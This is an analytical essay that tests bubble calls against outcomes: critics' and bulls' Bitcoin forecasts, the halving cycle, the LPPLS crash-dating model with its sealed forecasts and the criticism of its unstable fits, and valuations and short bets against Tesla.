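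A bubble call counts as right here if the price later fell to its level at the time of the call. The crash of 2018 stopped at $3,189, a price Bitcoin first reached in August 2017, so calls made between then and the December peak were right, while those made in the preceding two years of the same boom were too early. Dimon's call came about five weeks after this window opened. The window was about six weeks before the 2013 peak and a year before the 2021 peak. For the 2025 peak it is twenty months so far, since Cabral (2026), in *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow*, reports that the price is now at its lowest since January 2024. The windows have grown because the booms have become smaller. From low to peak, the price rose more than a hundredfold in the boom that ended in 2017 but only eightfold in the latest one.

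### What a bitcoin is worth

Critics and holders could settle much of this dispute if they agreed on Bitcoin's fundamental value. Bitcoin pays no dividend, interest or rent. If every payment d in Barlevy's formula is zero, the value is zero, and any positive price is a bubble. Dimon takes this position when he describes a cryptocurrency as "creating something out of nothing that to me is worth nothing."

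A dollar bill pays no income either. People hold money because it is useful, and a fair valuation would have to count that usefulness as a kind of income. Sceptics reply that Bitcoin works poorly as money. Yermack (2013), in *Is Bitcoin a Real Currency?*, concluded that it largely fails at the three standard functions of a currency, which are to serve in payments, store value and provide a unit for stating prices. Few merchants received even one Bitcoin payment a day, and Bitcoin's price swung far more than the value of any major currency. Merchants can now accept it more easily, but an asset that can lose half its price in a month is still a poor way to hold money needed for the next month's expenses.

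Alpha Architect (2013), an investment firm's blog, quotes Krugman's main complaint, that it was "completely unclear why BitCoin should be a stable store of value". It also quotes his fellow economist Brad DeLong, who argued that with gold, "if all else fails you can use it to make pretty things." Alpha Architect replied that gold's value comes from its scarcity and its use as money, and has little to do with jewellery.

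A defender might consider that reply half right and say that gold's price would surely be much lower if jewellers were the only buyers.

The case for Bitcoin is weakest on scarcity, because the cap of 21 million coins applies only to Bitcoin. Anyone can copy the software and start a rival coin, and thousands of people have. Holders correctly answer that the copies lack Bitcoin's users and reputation, but this means Bitcoin's value depends on other people continuing to prefer it.

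The optimistic valuations start from the world's savings. If people keep $20 trillion in gold and similar stores of value, and Bitcoin replaces a tenth of that, the roughly 20 million coins in existence would be worth $2 trillion, or $100,000 each. A share of 2% gives $20,000 a coin, and a share of zero gives nothing. The current price of $43,400 corresponds to a share of a little over 4%. The right share is unknown, and changing the guess by a few percentage points moves the result by tens of thousands of dollars. Analysts have also tried to value the network by its number of users.

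### One bubble, five bubbles or none

Holders often cite Bitcoin's recoveries as evidence that it is not a bubble. Critics pronounced it dead in 2011, 2015, 2018 and 2022, and each time it later rose to a record price.

By the price definition, Bitcoin has had five bubbles, because each of its five falls followed an enormous rise and exceeded the 40% that Greenwood and colleagues require for a crash. Goetzmann and colleagues use a stricter test, in which the crash must wipe out the whole preceding gain. If that gain is measured from the previous low, no Bitcoin crash since 2011 has come close to doing so, and the last four booms were not bubbles.

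Under the value definition, if a bitcoin is worth nothing, the December 2018 low of $3,189 was still $3,189 too high, so the bubble shrank by 84% and grew again without bursting. A sceptic who holds this view is describing one bubble that has lasted since Bitcoin first had a price, and can't cite the crashes as proof that the price returned to its true value. The recoveries don't prove that Bitcoin has value either, because new buyers hoping to resell can push up the price of a worthless asset. They do count against predictions that Bitcoin would not survive, and they make it harder to be confident that it is worth nothing, since a worthless asset would have had to keep a price above zero for more than sixteen years.

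The latest fall is also hard to interpret because unrelated news may have contributed to it. Inquisitr reports that in early December the US National Security Agency and large technology companies urged faster upgrades to encryption, because AI systems had made discoveries that could threaten it. Bitcoin depends on encryption to stop thieves from spending other people's coins. The agencies also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", and EconoTimes cautions that the timing alone doesn't show that these fears moved the price. If they did, this part of the fall is the kind Barlevy had in mind, a drop caused by unrelated bad news. Someone who called Bitcoin a bubble in 2025 because it pays no income would then be right about the direction of the price but not about the reason it fell. Most of the fall needs another explanation, because Belov puts Bitcoin at $59,713 on 2 December,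 already down 53% before the worst of the alarm.

### Did futures end the boom of 2017?

Hale, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2018) link Bitcoin's 2017 peak to the start of futures trading. In *How Futures Trading Changed Bitcoin Prices*, a letter from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, they point out that the price peaked on 17 December 2017, the day the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) began trading Bitcoin futures, and write that this "does not appear to be a coincidence."

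A futures contract sets a price today for settlement on a later date. If a pessimist sells a one-month contract at $19,000 and Bitcoin is at $14,000 when the month ends, the pessimist collects $5,000 without owning or borrowing a coin. Before such contracts existed, people who thought Bitcoin was absurdly overpriced could do little except stay away, so optimists set the price. Once pessimists could sell futures, they pushed the futures price down. Traders who held coins could then sell them and buy the cheaper futures, which pushed down the price of Bitcoin too.

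Ofek and Richardson make the same argument about internet stocks, with the end of lock-ups in place of the start of futures trading. Hale and colleagues compare Bitcoin with the American mortgage market, where the boom also ended after investors gained new ways of betting against it. They also check that the stock market as a whole did not move in a similar way at the time. Their explanation faces a difficulty, because Cboe, a rival Chicago exchange, had launched Bitcoin futures a week before the CME, when the price was still climbing. Hale and colleagues note that trading stayed thin until the CME joined, after which average daily volume was about six times larger.

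This explanation rests on one event. The CME had announced its plan on 31 October, when Bitcoin cost about $6,400. Buyers who understood what was coming should have become more cautious then, yet the price tripled. Pessimists could also already bet on a fall before December, on some offshore exchanges. And the 2017 boom has other explanations. John Griffin and Amin Shams, two finance researchers, traced a good part of the rise to purchases that followed dips in the price and were made with Tether, a digital token meant to be worth a dollar.

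Later price movements are a bigger problem for the theory. CME futures have traded ever since, and if they let pessimists influence the price, another boom should have been difficult. Yet Bitcoin rose more than twentyfold from December 2018 to November 2021. A defender could answer that the later booms were smaller than those before 2017, but booms had already been shrinking before futures were introduced. The theory may still explain why the 2017 run-up ended when it did, but it has a mixed record as a general rule for spotting peaks. The first American fund based on Bitcoin futures opened in October 2021, three weeks before a peak, whereas the funds that hold Bitcoin directly opened in January 2024, and the price then nearly tripled.

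A trader who believed the theory in advance could have sold on the day CME bitcoin futures began trading and done better than any critic in the table, but Hale and colleagues did not publish it until May 2018, about five months later.

### The four-year cycle

Many Bitcoin traders time the market with a simpler rule of thumb. The network pays new coins to "miners", the people whose computers process its transactions, and about every four years the software cuts this payment in half. Traders call this a halving and know its approximate date years ahead. They expect the price to peak in the year after each halving, fall for about a year, and then begin to climb again.

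| Halving | Next peak | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2012 | 30 November 2013 | 367 |
| 9 July 2016 | 17 December 2017 | 526 |
| 11 May 2020 | 10 November 2021 | 548 |
| 20 April 2024 | 6 October 2025 | 534 |

Adding the previous two gaps between halving and peak to the date of the April 2024 halving gives a peak between 28 September and 20 October 2025. Bitcoin peaked on 6 October. In June 2024, with Bitcoin near $68,000, the veteran commodities trader Peter Brandt publicly used the spacing of past cycles to project a high of $130,000 to $150,000 around the end of August or early September 2025. He gave a 25% chance that the price had already peaked. His projection was about a month early and slightly too high. No other Bitcoin timing call discussed here was nearly as accurate.

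Following the rule still took some nerve, because some firms disagreed with it. In December 2025 the research firm Bernstein said that Bitcoin had broken out of the four-year pattern and was in a longer boom. The asset manager Grayscale also expected the cycle to end, and forecast a new record in the first half of 2026. No new record came, and by early June the price was below $60,000.

If a peak were equally likely to fall at any time in a four-year period, a forecaster would have a one in sixteen chance of naming the right three months by luck. One correct forecast is therefore good evidence, but the rule has been tested only twice, in 2021 and 2025, because the peaks of 2013 and 2017 suggested it in the first place. The 2021 result was also close. Bitcoin reached almost $65,000 that April, then fell by half before climbing to $68,770 in November. Had the November peak been 6% lower, the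 top of that cycle would have come eleven months after the halving instead of eighteen. Belov makes the same point about the choice of peak, and calls three earlier sequences "a remarkably small sample".

The mechanism is also doubtful. A halving should reduce selling by miners, because they receive fewer new coins. This mattered in 2012, when the halving cut yearly supply growth from about 25% to 12.5%. The 2024 halving cut it from about 1.7% to 0.8%, removing some 450 coins a day, worth around $800 million a month at a price of $60,000. In November 2026, investors pulled about $6.2 billion out of American Bitcoin funds, which Belov calculates as nearly eight months' worth of new coins. The reduction in new coins therefore seems too small to set the date of a peak. And since everybody knows the schedule, buyers should have allowed for each halving long before it happened.

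Other four-year patterns fit equally well. All four halvings fell in the year of an American presidential election, so all four peaks came in the first year of a presidential term, and four data points are too few to show whether the peaks follow the halvings or the elections. Interest rates could also explain the crashes. The Federal Reserve was raising them during the crashes of 2018 and 2022, and Daodu notes that the yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5% during the present one. Belief in the four-year cycle may also help cause it, if enough holders sell in the fourth year because they expect everyone else to.

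News reports explain the current crash mostly without the halving. Ya Libnan's *Bitcoin sinking to lowest level since October 2024* (2026) links the June fall to speculators chasing other assets and to a small sale by Strategy, a company known for buying and holding Bitcoin. Cabral's report traces the autumn decline to a $6.3 billion breach at the exchange Binance in October. These explanations could all be true and still be compatible with a cycle, since some piece of bad news will usually set off a fall in a market that is ready for one. They could also mean that the halving rule has no causal basis and that the October 2025 peak was the third or fourth to match it by luck.

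The cycle has been a less reliable guide to when prices will bottom. Earlier declines lasted between 12 months and 410 days. On 2 December, day 422 of the latest decline, Belov wrote that a lasting low was plausible on timing alone, but warned that a drawdown of 75% to 84%, as in the past, would imply a price between about $20,000 and $31,500. Three days later Bitcoin was almost a third cheaper, so a timing error of only a few weeks was expensive for anyone who had bought based on the cycle.

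### The bulls' targets

Forecasts by Bitcoin's optimists are easier to check than those by its critics, because optimists tend to name a price and a date. Some of their forecasts have been right. In April 2023, when a coin cost about $27,500, the bank Standard Chartered forecast $100,000 by the end of 2024. The price passed that level almost four weeks before the deadline, though it fell to about $93,000 by New Year's Eve.

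After its correct forecast, the bank set a higher target. For most of 2025, it predicted that Bitcoin would end the year at $200,000. The price peaked at $126,080 and finished the year at about $87,500, 56% below the target. Bernstein had the same target for 2025, then forecast $150,000 for 2026. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the price would have to rise by 245% to reach that level.

Forecasters can postpone the date of a prediction, as the venture capitalist Tim Draper did. In April 2018, with Bitcoin near $8,000, he predicted that it would reach $250,000 by 2022. In late 2022, with the price around $16,500, he extended the deadline by six months. Bitcoin missed that deadline too, and has still reached only half his figure.

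Draper was right about the direction of Bitcoin's price. Someone who bought on his prediction in 2018 had doubled their money by the end of 2022 and has more than five times as much today. Dimon had correctly warned of a crash seven months earlier, but listeners who never bought missed a tenfold gain. Neither forecast would have told an investor when to sell.

This excuse doesn't apply to the later targets. Someone who bought at $87,500 at the end of 2025, hoping for Bernstein's target of $150,000, has lost half their money. Inquisitr reports that Standard Chartered has halved its forecast for 2027 to $100,000, which would still require a 130% price rise.

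## A model that dates Bitcoin crashes from the price curve

Didier Sornette, a physicist at ETH Zurich, claims that the shape of a price curve can show roughly when a bubble will end. This is a bolder claim than the halving rule, which takes its dates from a calendar. He and his colleagues have worked on the idea since the 1990s, and no other group has made a more developed case that the end of a bubble can be predicted. In *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance*, published in 1999, Anders Johansen, Sornette and Olivier Ledoit reported that the pattern they look for essentially never appeared in about 100,000 years of simulated trading.

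### Growth that cannot last

An investment that gains 5% every year grows exponentially, and in principle it can do so forever. Sornette's bubbles grow faster than that, because the growth rate itself keeps rising. He attributes this mainly to herding, in which rising prices attract new buyers, as in Shiller's social epidemic, and their purchases speed up the rise. The group's model, the log-periodic power law singularity or LPPLS, describes such a price with one equation. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2011), in *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model*, write it like this:

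ln p(t) = A + B (tc − t)^m + C (tc − t)^m cos( ω ln(tc − t) − φ )

Here p is the price on day t, and ln is the natural logarithm. A computer searches for the seven parameter values that bring the curve closest to past prices.

| Parameter | What it does |
|---|---|
| tc | The critical time, when the bubble must end |
| A | The logarithm of the price at the critical time |
| B | A negative number that sets how far the price starts below its final level |
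| m | A number between 0 and 1; a smaller m packs more of the rise into the last days |
| C | The size of the swings around the trend |
| ω | How quickly the swings get shorter |
| φ | Where in a swing the curve begins |

The acceleration is easiest to see without the swings, so suppose C is 0, B is −0.1, m is 0.5 and the final price is 100. The price is about 14 at 400 days before the critical time, then rises through 22, 37 and 61 to 100. Each step is a gain of about 65%, and the steps take 175, 125, 75 and 25 days. At the critical time the price is still finite, but its growth rate is infinite. This is the singularity in the model's name. No real market can grow infinitely fast, so the acceleration must end by then.

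The swings are supposed to come from a contest between traders who expect further gains and traders who fear a crash. They shorten by a constant ratio. If ω is 10, each swing lasts a little over half as long as the one before, so high points might come 100, 53, 28 and 15 days before the end. An analyst can extrapolate from the shrinking intervals to the date when they would reach zero.

The theory behind the curve relies on the hazard rate, which is the chance that a crash begins in the next period, given that it has not begun yet. If a crash would wipe out 30% of the price and has a 2% chance of starting this month, investors need an extra gain of 0.6% this month to stay in. If the chance rises to 10%, they need 3%. On this account, the price grows faster because a crash is becoming more likely, so the hazard rate can be estimated from the acceleration. A bubble with a constant 10% chance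 of vanishing each year would not show this acceleration.

Even if all of this is right, the crash may not come at the critical time. It can come earlier, or the bubble can end without a crash if the price stops climbing. With m between 0 and 1, the total chance of a crash before the critical time stays below 100%, which is why a rational investor might stay invested.

### Valuing Bitcoin by its users

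*Are Bitcoin bubbles predictable?* (Wheatley, Sornette and colleagues, 2019) combines this model with an estimate of what Bitcoin is worth. The researchers posted it in March 2018, three months after the peak, and published it in June 2019.

Their valuation starts from Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb from the 1980s that the value of a network grows with the square of the number of its users. A telephone is of little use to its only owner, and each new subscriber gives all the others one more person to call. Wheatley and colleagues let the data choose the exponent instead of assuming that it is 2. They used 2,782 daily values, from July 2010 to February 2018, to relate the market value of all bitcoins to the number of active users:

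ln(market value) = 1.51 + 1.69 ln(active users)

With an exponent of 1.69, doubling the number of users multiplies the value by about 3.2, rather than the 4 that Metcalfe's law predicts. In the preprint, Wheatley, Sornette and colleagues (2018) suggest that the exponent is lower because each user deals with only some of the others, whereas Metcalfe's law assumes that every user can usefully deal with every other. An exponent near 1.67 would mean that in a network of a million people, each deals with about 10,000 others.

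The formula accounts for 95% of the variation, but two series that both grow enormously will nearly always fit each other well, as Wheatley and colleagues concede in a footnote to the preprint. Their "users" are active Bitcoin addresses, and one person can have many. A more basic problem is that a soaring price attracts users, so part of what the formula counts as value may be a product of the bubble. They smoothed the user numbers to remove short-term effects of this kind, but smoothing does little to correct for a boom that lasts two years.

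The fitted line runs through the middle of the data, including the bubbles, so they also drew two lower lines by eye to estimate a floor. They then projected all three lines to the end of 2018, assuming that the number of users would keep growing.

| Formula | Value in early 2018 | Projection for the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted line, exponent 1.69 | $44 billion | $77 billion |
| Lower line, exponent 1.75 | $22 billion | $39 billion |
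| Lower line, Metcalfe's exponent of 2 | $33 billion | $64 billion |
| Actual market value | $170 billion | About $65 billion |

By the first three figures, Bitcoin in early 2018 cost about four to eight times what it was worth. But when Wheatley and colleagues used only data from 2016 onwards, the exponent rose above 2.5 and the estimate fell to about twice its worth. Even so, this valuation is more useful than the ones based on gold, because it gives a number that can be tested against later prices.

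### Bubbles dated after they burst

Wheatley and colleagues identify four large bubbles between 2012 and 2017. The last ran for 924 days, from June 2015 to December 2017, and Bitcoin's market value grew 103-fold in that time. They used only its final phase, starting in March 2017, for their test of crash dates.

They rescaled each bubble to begin at 0 and peak at 1, then cut off the last 5% or 2.5% of the data and used the model to estimate when the bubble would end. They fitted the curve to the ratio of market value to the Metcalfe floor, not to the price itself. The intervals below should contain the critical time with 95% confidence.

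| Bubble | Rise in market value | Interval from 95% of the data | Interval from 97.5% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to August 2012 | 3 times | 0.98 to 1.08 | 0.99 to 1.08 |
| January to April 2013 | 20 times | 0.98 to 1.00 | 1.05 to 1.07 |
| October to November 2013 | 7 times | 1.01 to 1.02 | 1.04 to 1.08 |
| March to December 2017 | 19 times | 0.97 to 0.98 | 1.01 to 1.06 |

Only three of these eight intervals include 1, the actual peak, and one of those only just reaches it. Wheatley and colleagues still describe the intervals as consistent with the true dates. They argue that the critical time is the latest possible end of a bubble as well as the most probable one, so a bubble may burst before the interval begins. This explains four of the five misses, but not the interval of 0.97 to 0.98 for 2017, because that bubble lasted several days past its supposed latest date. An interval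 that gives only a latest date is also much less useful to a trader than one that gives the date.

The warnings also came only days before the crashes. The autumn bubble of 2013 lasted 47 days, so a forecaster with data from the first 95% of that period had about two days left. For the April 2013 bubble, the forecaster would have had five days.

More importantly, none of these were forecasts, because cutting a bubble off at 95% of its length requires knowing when it ended. Wheatley and colleagues also ran a longer exercise, closer to real forecasting, in which they moved through 2017 day by day and found a strong alarm about two weeks before the peak. But they limited the bubble's start to between 250 and 360 days before the turning point, a range they could set only because they knew the turning point.

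Wheatley and colleagues didn't allow m to fall below 0.1, and for three of the four bubbles the best value was exactly 0.1, which suggests that a lower value would have fit better. For 2017, adding the swings to the plain accelerating curve did not improve the fit by a statistically significant amount.

Other studies of the 2017 peak have the same limitation. Bianchetti, Ricci and Scaringi (2017), in *Are cryptocurrencies real financial bubbles?*, found signs of a bubble in mid-December 2017 "anticipating the large crashes observed thereafter", but they finished their first version on 23 December, six days after the peak. Gerlach, Demos and Sornette (2019), in *Dissection of Bitcoin’s multiscale bubble history from January 2012 to February 2018*, found three major peaks and ten smaller ones, and tested their predictions from what they call fictitious "present" times before each crash.

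They also date the start of the long 2017 bubble to January 2016, seven months later than Wheatley and colleagues do. Sornette is an author of both papers, so even his own group has not settled on a start date in hindsight. An outsider fitting the curve in real time has a good deal of freedom in choosing one.

### Two statements about the future

In March 2018, Wheatley and colleagues wrote that they expected "many months of volatile sideways" prices, and they published the projections for the end of the year.

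The market value of $170 billion that Wheatley and colleagues cited corresponds to about $10,000 a coin. From April to mid-November 2018 the price moved between roughly $5,800 and $10,000, which is a fair match for "volatile sideways", although the trend was down. The price then halved within about a month. They had also compared the market with early 2014, which was followed by a year of "sideways and downward movement", and that description fit better. The forecast was good on direction but too vague on timing to score, because "many months" could mean four or fourteen.

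One of the three projected values was surprisingly accurate. At the end of 2018 a bitcoin cost about $3,740, so the roughly 17.5 million coins in existence had a market value of about $65 billion. The projection with Metcalfe's exponent was $64 billion. The fitted line was 18% too high and the remaining line 40% too low, so the three ranged from about $2,200 to $4,400 a coin. The projections were of Bitcoin's fundamental value, and Wheatley and colleagues never said that the price would fall to that level by December.

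The estimates of $22 billion to $44 billion for early 2018 look worse. Even at the low of $3,189 that December, all bitcoins together were worth about $56 billion, so their total value never fell to the range the formulas had given nine months earlier.

By November 2021 the market value had reached about $1.3 trillion, more than seven times the level that Wheatley and colleagues had considered at least four times too high. Their forecast of user growth cannot explain this, because the 2.16 million active users they expected by January 2022 would give a value between $120 billion and $230 billion under the three formulas. They had warned that their long-term predictions were "effectively meaningless", so it would be unfair to count this as a failed forecast. Still, somebody who sold at $10,000 because of the valuation and waited for the price to fall to it never got the chance to buy back,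 and Bitcoin now costs more than four times what they sold it for.

Even if the price in 2021 was another bubble, as a defender could argue, the market value fell no lower than about $300 billion in the crash that followed, well above the $170 billion of early 2018.

### The sealed forecasts

Years before the Bitcoin papers, Sornette's group set up a test to guard against hindsight, under conditions that few people who call bubbles have accepted. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) wrote down their forecasts, kept them private and published only a digital fingerprint of each file, a string of characters computed from the text that would change if even one letter of the forecast did. They released the files six months later, so anyone could check that the group had not altered or dropped any.

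The first round covered four assets. For each, the group gave a window with a 60% chance of containing the end of the bubble and a wider window with a 90% chance.

| Asset | 60% window | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian share index | 27 October to 29 November 2009 | The rise stopped; an 11% fall came later |
| European corporate bonds | 27 October 2009 to 16 January 2010 | Growth had already slowed before the forecast; the largest fall was 0.7% |
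| Gold | 5 November 2009 to 25 February 2010 | A 13% fall over 68 days |
| Cotton | 31 December 2009 to 16 March 2010 | A 12% fall, then a steep recovery |

Sornette and colleagues counted Brazil and gold as successes, admitted that the bond bubble had ended before they forecast its end, and left cotton undecided. None of the falls comes near the 40% that Greenwood and colleagues require for a crash. Gold's wider window was also almost eleven months long. Sornette's group explained that very large bubbles burst only once or twice a decade, so testing the method on them would take too long "in relation to, say, an academic career". Shiller's joke about predicting the next ten bubbles is about the same difficulty.

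In May 2010, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010) sealed forecasts for a second set of seven bubbles, four of them with dates. The set included gold again, now priced in Swiss francs, and the Nasdaq, with a 60% window from 5 July to 12 August. The Nasdaq had already peaked on 23 April. It reached its lowest close of the year on 2 July, three days before the window opened, so an investor who sold during the window would have sold near the bottom. By the end of December the index was above its April level.

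In the third and largest round, in November 2010, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) named 27 bubbles and gave dates for 25 of them. The bubbles were in share indexes from London to Jakarta, individual companies such as Starbucks, several commodities and the Australian dollar, among others. When they opened the files in May 2011, they marked 15 of the dates as good (1), five as unclear (0) and three as bad (−1). The other two have no mark.

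There are three reasons to discount the score of 15 out of 23. The group graded its own forecasts and called the grades "somewhat subjective". It had not defined success in advance or worked out how many hits to expect by chance. And at least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of the last data used, 10 November 2010. World markets dipped together that week, so the 15 hits were closer to one successful forecast than to 15 separate ones.

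Some of the hits also look generous by the standards used for Dimon or Shiller. The Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the exchange, got top marks, but it fell only about 4% in mid-November and was well above its earlier high by the time the group published the marks. Cotton had a 60% window of just two days, 12 and 13 November, and its price did drop sharply that week. By March 2011, however, it had climbed to a record far above its November price. The model may have detected that these markets were vulnerable to a setback, but it did not identify the end of a bubble as most people would understand the phrase.

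### The dispute over unstable fits

Brée and Joseph (2013) criticise the model in detail in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*, first circulated in 2010. They looked at Hong Kong's Hang Seng share index from 1970 to 2008 and found 11 crashes, which they defined as falls of at least 25% within 60 trading days of a peak. Johansen and Sornette had earlier reported that m and ω fall within certain ranges before a crash. In Brée and Joseph's best fits, both parameters were within those ranges for 7 of the 11 crashes. The fairest test was the three crashes that had not been used to set the ranges, and the parameters were within them for only one of the three, the crash of 2007.

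For 2007 the model gave the exact day, and Brée and Joseph credit it for that, but they had fitted it to prices right up to the peak. When they also used prices up to the peak for 2000, the best fit put the crash 290 days away, while another fit, whose typical error was only 5% larger, put it 9 days away. For 1980 the two fits put it 52 and 3 days away. Critics call the fits unstable because curves that match past prices about equally well can give very different dates.

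Brée and Joseph also objected that Johansen and Sornette had moved the starting date of the bubble, apparently by eye, for half of the Hong Kong crashes they studied. They further objected that in 18 of 30 published cases the fitted curve sloped downwards for part of the bubble. This is inconsistent with the theory, in which a falling expected price would imply a negative probability of a crash.

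In their reply to the early version, Sornette and colleagues conceded the point about the slopes, calling it "well taken and convincing". They said that most newer work excludes such fits, and suggested that some bubbles may follow different rules. But excluding them can make the model miss crashes. Brée and Joseph cite a study of the Dow Jones index by Hans-Christian Graf von Bothmer and Christian Meister, who imposed the restriction along with a limit on ω. The model flagged only 65 of the 229 periods that were followed by a crash within a year.

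Sornette and colleagues agreed that a single fit is too unstable to rely on. They proposed fitting the curve many times with different starting dates, keeping all the good fits and treating the spread of critical times as a probability forecast. To show that this works, they generated 200 artificial price series from their own equation, added noise, and hid everything after day 240. The true critical time was day 300, and the average estimate was day 296, with a standard deviation of about 20 days.

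Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, ran a similar experiment and were much more pessimistic. They call the equation "sloppy", meaning that some of its parameters can change a lot while the fit hardly changes, and the critical time is among the sloppiest. In their artificial data, the standard deviation of the estimated critical time was about half the time remaining. The 95% range therefore ran from the day of the warning to twice the true distance.

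The two results are similar despite the difference in tone. With 60 days to go, the standard deviation is about 20 days in one experiment and 30 in the other. Even the smaller figure implies a 95% window about 80 days wide. That would be impressive for a forecaster, and much more precise than anything Dimon or Roubini attempted. But both teams generated their artificial prices with the LPPLS equation. Real prices need not follow it, so real errors should be larger.

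Sornette and colleagues also limit the model to crashes that a market brings on itself, not those caused by outside news. Of the 49 extreme falls they counted, 25 were self-inflicted and 22 were caused by news. The distinction is reasonable, but people can use it to excuse almost any miss unless someone sorts the crashes before fitting the curve. Later users have not always followed it. *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025), a study of the Tehran stock exchange, lists the American crash of 2020 among the model's successes while describing it as COVID-induced. If the curve also fits before a crash set off by a virus, a good fit is weaker evidence than it seems.

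### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly refined the model or combined it with other tools. *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (2025) adds signals of investor behaviour to the price curve. In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), Wang and Chen include LPPLS in a set of tests for AI stocks but warn that it needs careful calibration. Both approaches still leave the critical time uncertain.

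*When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* (2026) applies the equation to simulated networks that are about to fail. A test for genuine quickening swings was reliable only once the swings reached roughly 2% to 5% of the size of the trend. In simulations without built-in swings, the fitted curves had almost no predictive value. In the Bitcoin fits by Wheatley and colleagues, the swings in both 2013 bubbles were less than 1% of the trend. The threshold may be different for market prices, but swings that small are a weak basis for predicting the date of a crash.

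The main rival to LPPLS is a family of statistical tests for explosive growth, which check whether a price tends to rise by more when it is already high. They identify the days when a market is in a bubble but don't predict when the bubble will end. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026) applies an adapted version to Nvidia, Broadcom and Tesla because the older version assumes steadier price swings than these shares have.

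Li, Zhong and Li (2026), in *Forecasting Explosive Bubble Regimes in Bitcoin Time Series with Multi-Step Ensemble Learning*, asked whether such states are predictable. They found 30 episodes in Bitcoin's price between January 2016 and April 2026, covering 455 days in total. They trained nine machine-learning models to forecast whether a bubble state would occur within the next one, three or seven days, and tested them on later data not used in training. No type of model performed best at every horizon, and the forecasts over the longer horizons missed many of the bubble days. Seven days is also much shorter than the horizon of months that Sornette's group hopes for.

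The last bubble episode the test found ended on 17 December 2024, although the data run to April 2026. So it found no bubble at the October 2025 peak, despite the crash that followed. This is probably because the final part of the rise was slow, with a gain of only about 20% between January and October. Like the test, LPPLS looks for acceleration, and it would probably have found little in those months.

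## Betting against Tesla, 2013 to 2026

Bitcoin's critics could not agree on what a valuation should include, but Tesla's critics had company accounts to work from, and several published estimates of what a share was worth. Tesla makes electric cars, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, also controls the rocket company SpaceX. Tesla's shares have traded publicly since June 2010. They closed at $413.73 on 30 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX, Tesla Shares Rise on Report of Possible Year-End Agreement* (2026).

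Tesla split its shares five for one in August 2020 and three for one in August 2022. The prices below are adjusted for these splits, so a price from 2014 is divided by 15 and one from early 2021 by 3.

### Worth 40% of the price

Between March 2013 and February 2014 Tesla's share price rose almost sevenfold, from $2.44 to $16.87, while an index of other carmakers gained 16%. Two finance professors, Aswath Damodaran of New York University and Bradford Cornell of the California Institute of Technology, saw the rise as an unusually good chance to test whether investors' mood can drive a price. They explain in *Tesla: Anatomy of a Run-up* (2014) that it is hard to say how fast a social media company should grow, because its industry is new. The car industry is old and grows slowly, so a carmaker that expands very fast must take sales from rivals, whose profits show roughly what it can hope to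 earn.

They forecast Tesla's revenue, assumed a profit margin for the mature company, subtracted the investment needed to get there, and discounted the resulting cash to the present. Their generous inputs included a long period of 70% revenue growth, as Cornell (2016) recalls in *The Tesla Run-Up*. Damodaran, quoted in NYU Stern's *Prof. Aswath Damodaran finds that Tesla's fair market value*, described the result as a company as large as Audi with margins closer to Porsche's. The model still gave a value of only $6.69 a share, about 40% of the market price.

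Neither man advised selling short. Damodaran (2013) wrote that he had no short position and didn't plan to take one, and in February 2014 he said that short sellers were "getting steam rolled" (NYU Stern, *Prof. Aswath Damodaran discusses Tesla's stock value*, 2014).

Tesla's share price fell to $9.58 in February 2016, 43% below its level in the study. It never fell to $6.69, and it is now about 25 times the price Damodaran and Cornell thought too high. Tesla also outgrew their forecast. Its revenue passed Audi's 2013 level in 2022, when its operating margin reached almost 17%. The margin has since fallen to 2.6%, according to Xinhua's *Tesla's Q3 net profit falls 43 pct* (2026).

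Both professors kept revising their estimates. The later figures in this table come from *Making Sense of Tesla's Run-up* (2021).

| Date | Valuation by | Price | Estimated value | Value as a share of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2014 | Damodaran and Cornell | $16.87 | $6.69 | 40% |
| January 2020 | Damodaran | $38.73 | $28.44 | 73% |
| November 2020 | Cornell's firm | About $167 | $48.24 | 29% |
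| April 2021 | Damodaran | $236.48 | $59.40 | 25% |

Damodaran thought Tesla was overpriced on every date he appears in the table. But his estimate for 2021 is three and a half times the price he had considered far too high in 2014. If the 2021 estimate was right, someone who bought at the 2014 price earned about 19% a year in fundamental value alone, which makes it hard to argue that they overpaid. A defender of the 2014 study could answer that Tesla was lucky, and that a sensible forecast should not have counted on luck.

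Damodaran once thought the shares were cheap. He bought some in June 2019 at about $12 and sold them in January 2020 at about $43. The price then rose almost tenfold in under two years.

### Three short sellers

Jim Chanos, whose firm Kynikos Associates had profited from the collapse of the energy company Enron, began betting against Tesla around 2015. He thought it was a heavily indebted carmaker that investors priced like a technology company. In September 2016, when Tesla was about to buy SolarCity, a struggling solar-panel business that Musk chaired, Chanos called the combined company a "walking insolvency".

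David Einhorn of Greenlight Capital shorted Lehman Brothers before it failed in 2008. In an October 2018 letter to his investors, he compared Tesla to Lehman and argued that the carmaker's problems were about to catch up with it.

These arguments were stronger than they look now. Musk later said that Tesla was about a month from bankruptcy at its worst point, between 2017 and 2019. It escaped partly because its share price rose so high that it could raise $12 billion in 2020 by selling new shares, at prices the bears thought absurd. The money removed the danger that Chanos had pointed to. Selling overpriced shares can therefore strengthen a company.

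Michael Burry, the investor whose bet against American mortgages became the subject of *The Big Short*, announced in December 2020 that he was short Tesla and advised Musk to sell more shares at the "current ridiculous price". In filings for early 2021 he reported put options on 800,100 shares. Those shares were worth more than $500 million, which newspapers described as the size of his bet, but Burry would have paid much less for the options.

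| Call | Call price | Lowest close since | Low against call price | 30 November 2026 against call price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damodaran and Cornell, February 2014 | $16.87 | $9.58 | 43% below | 25 times |
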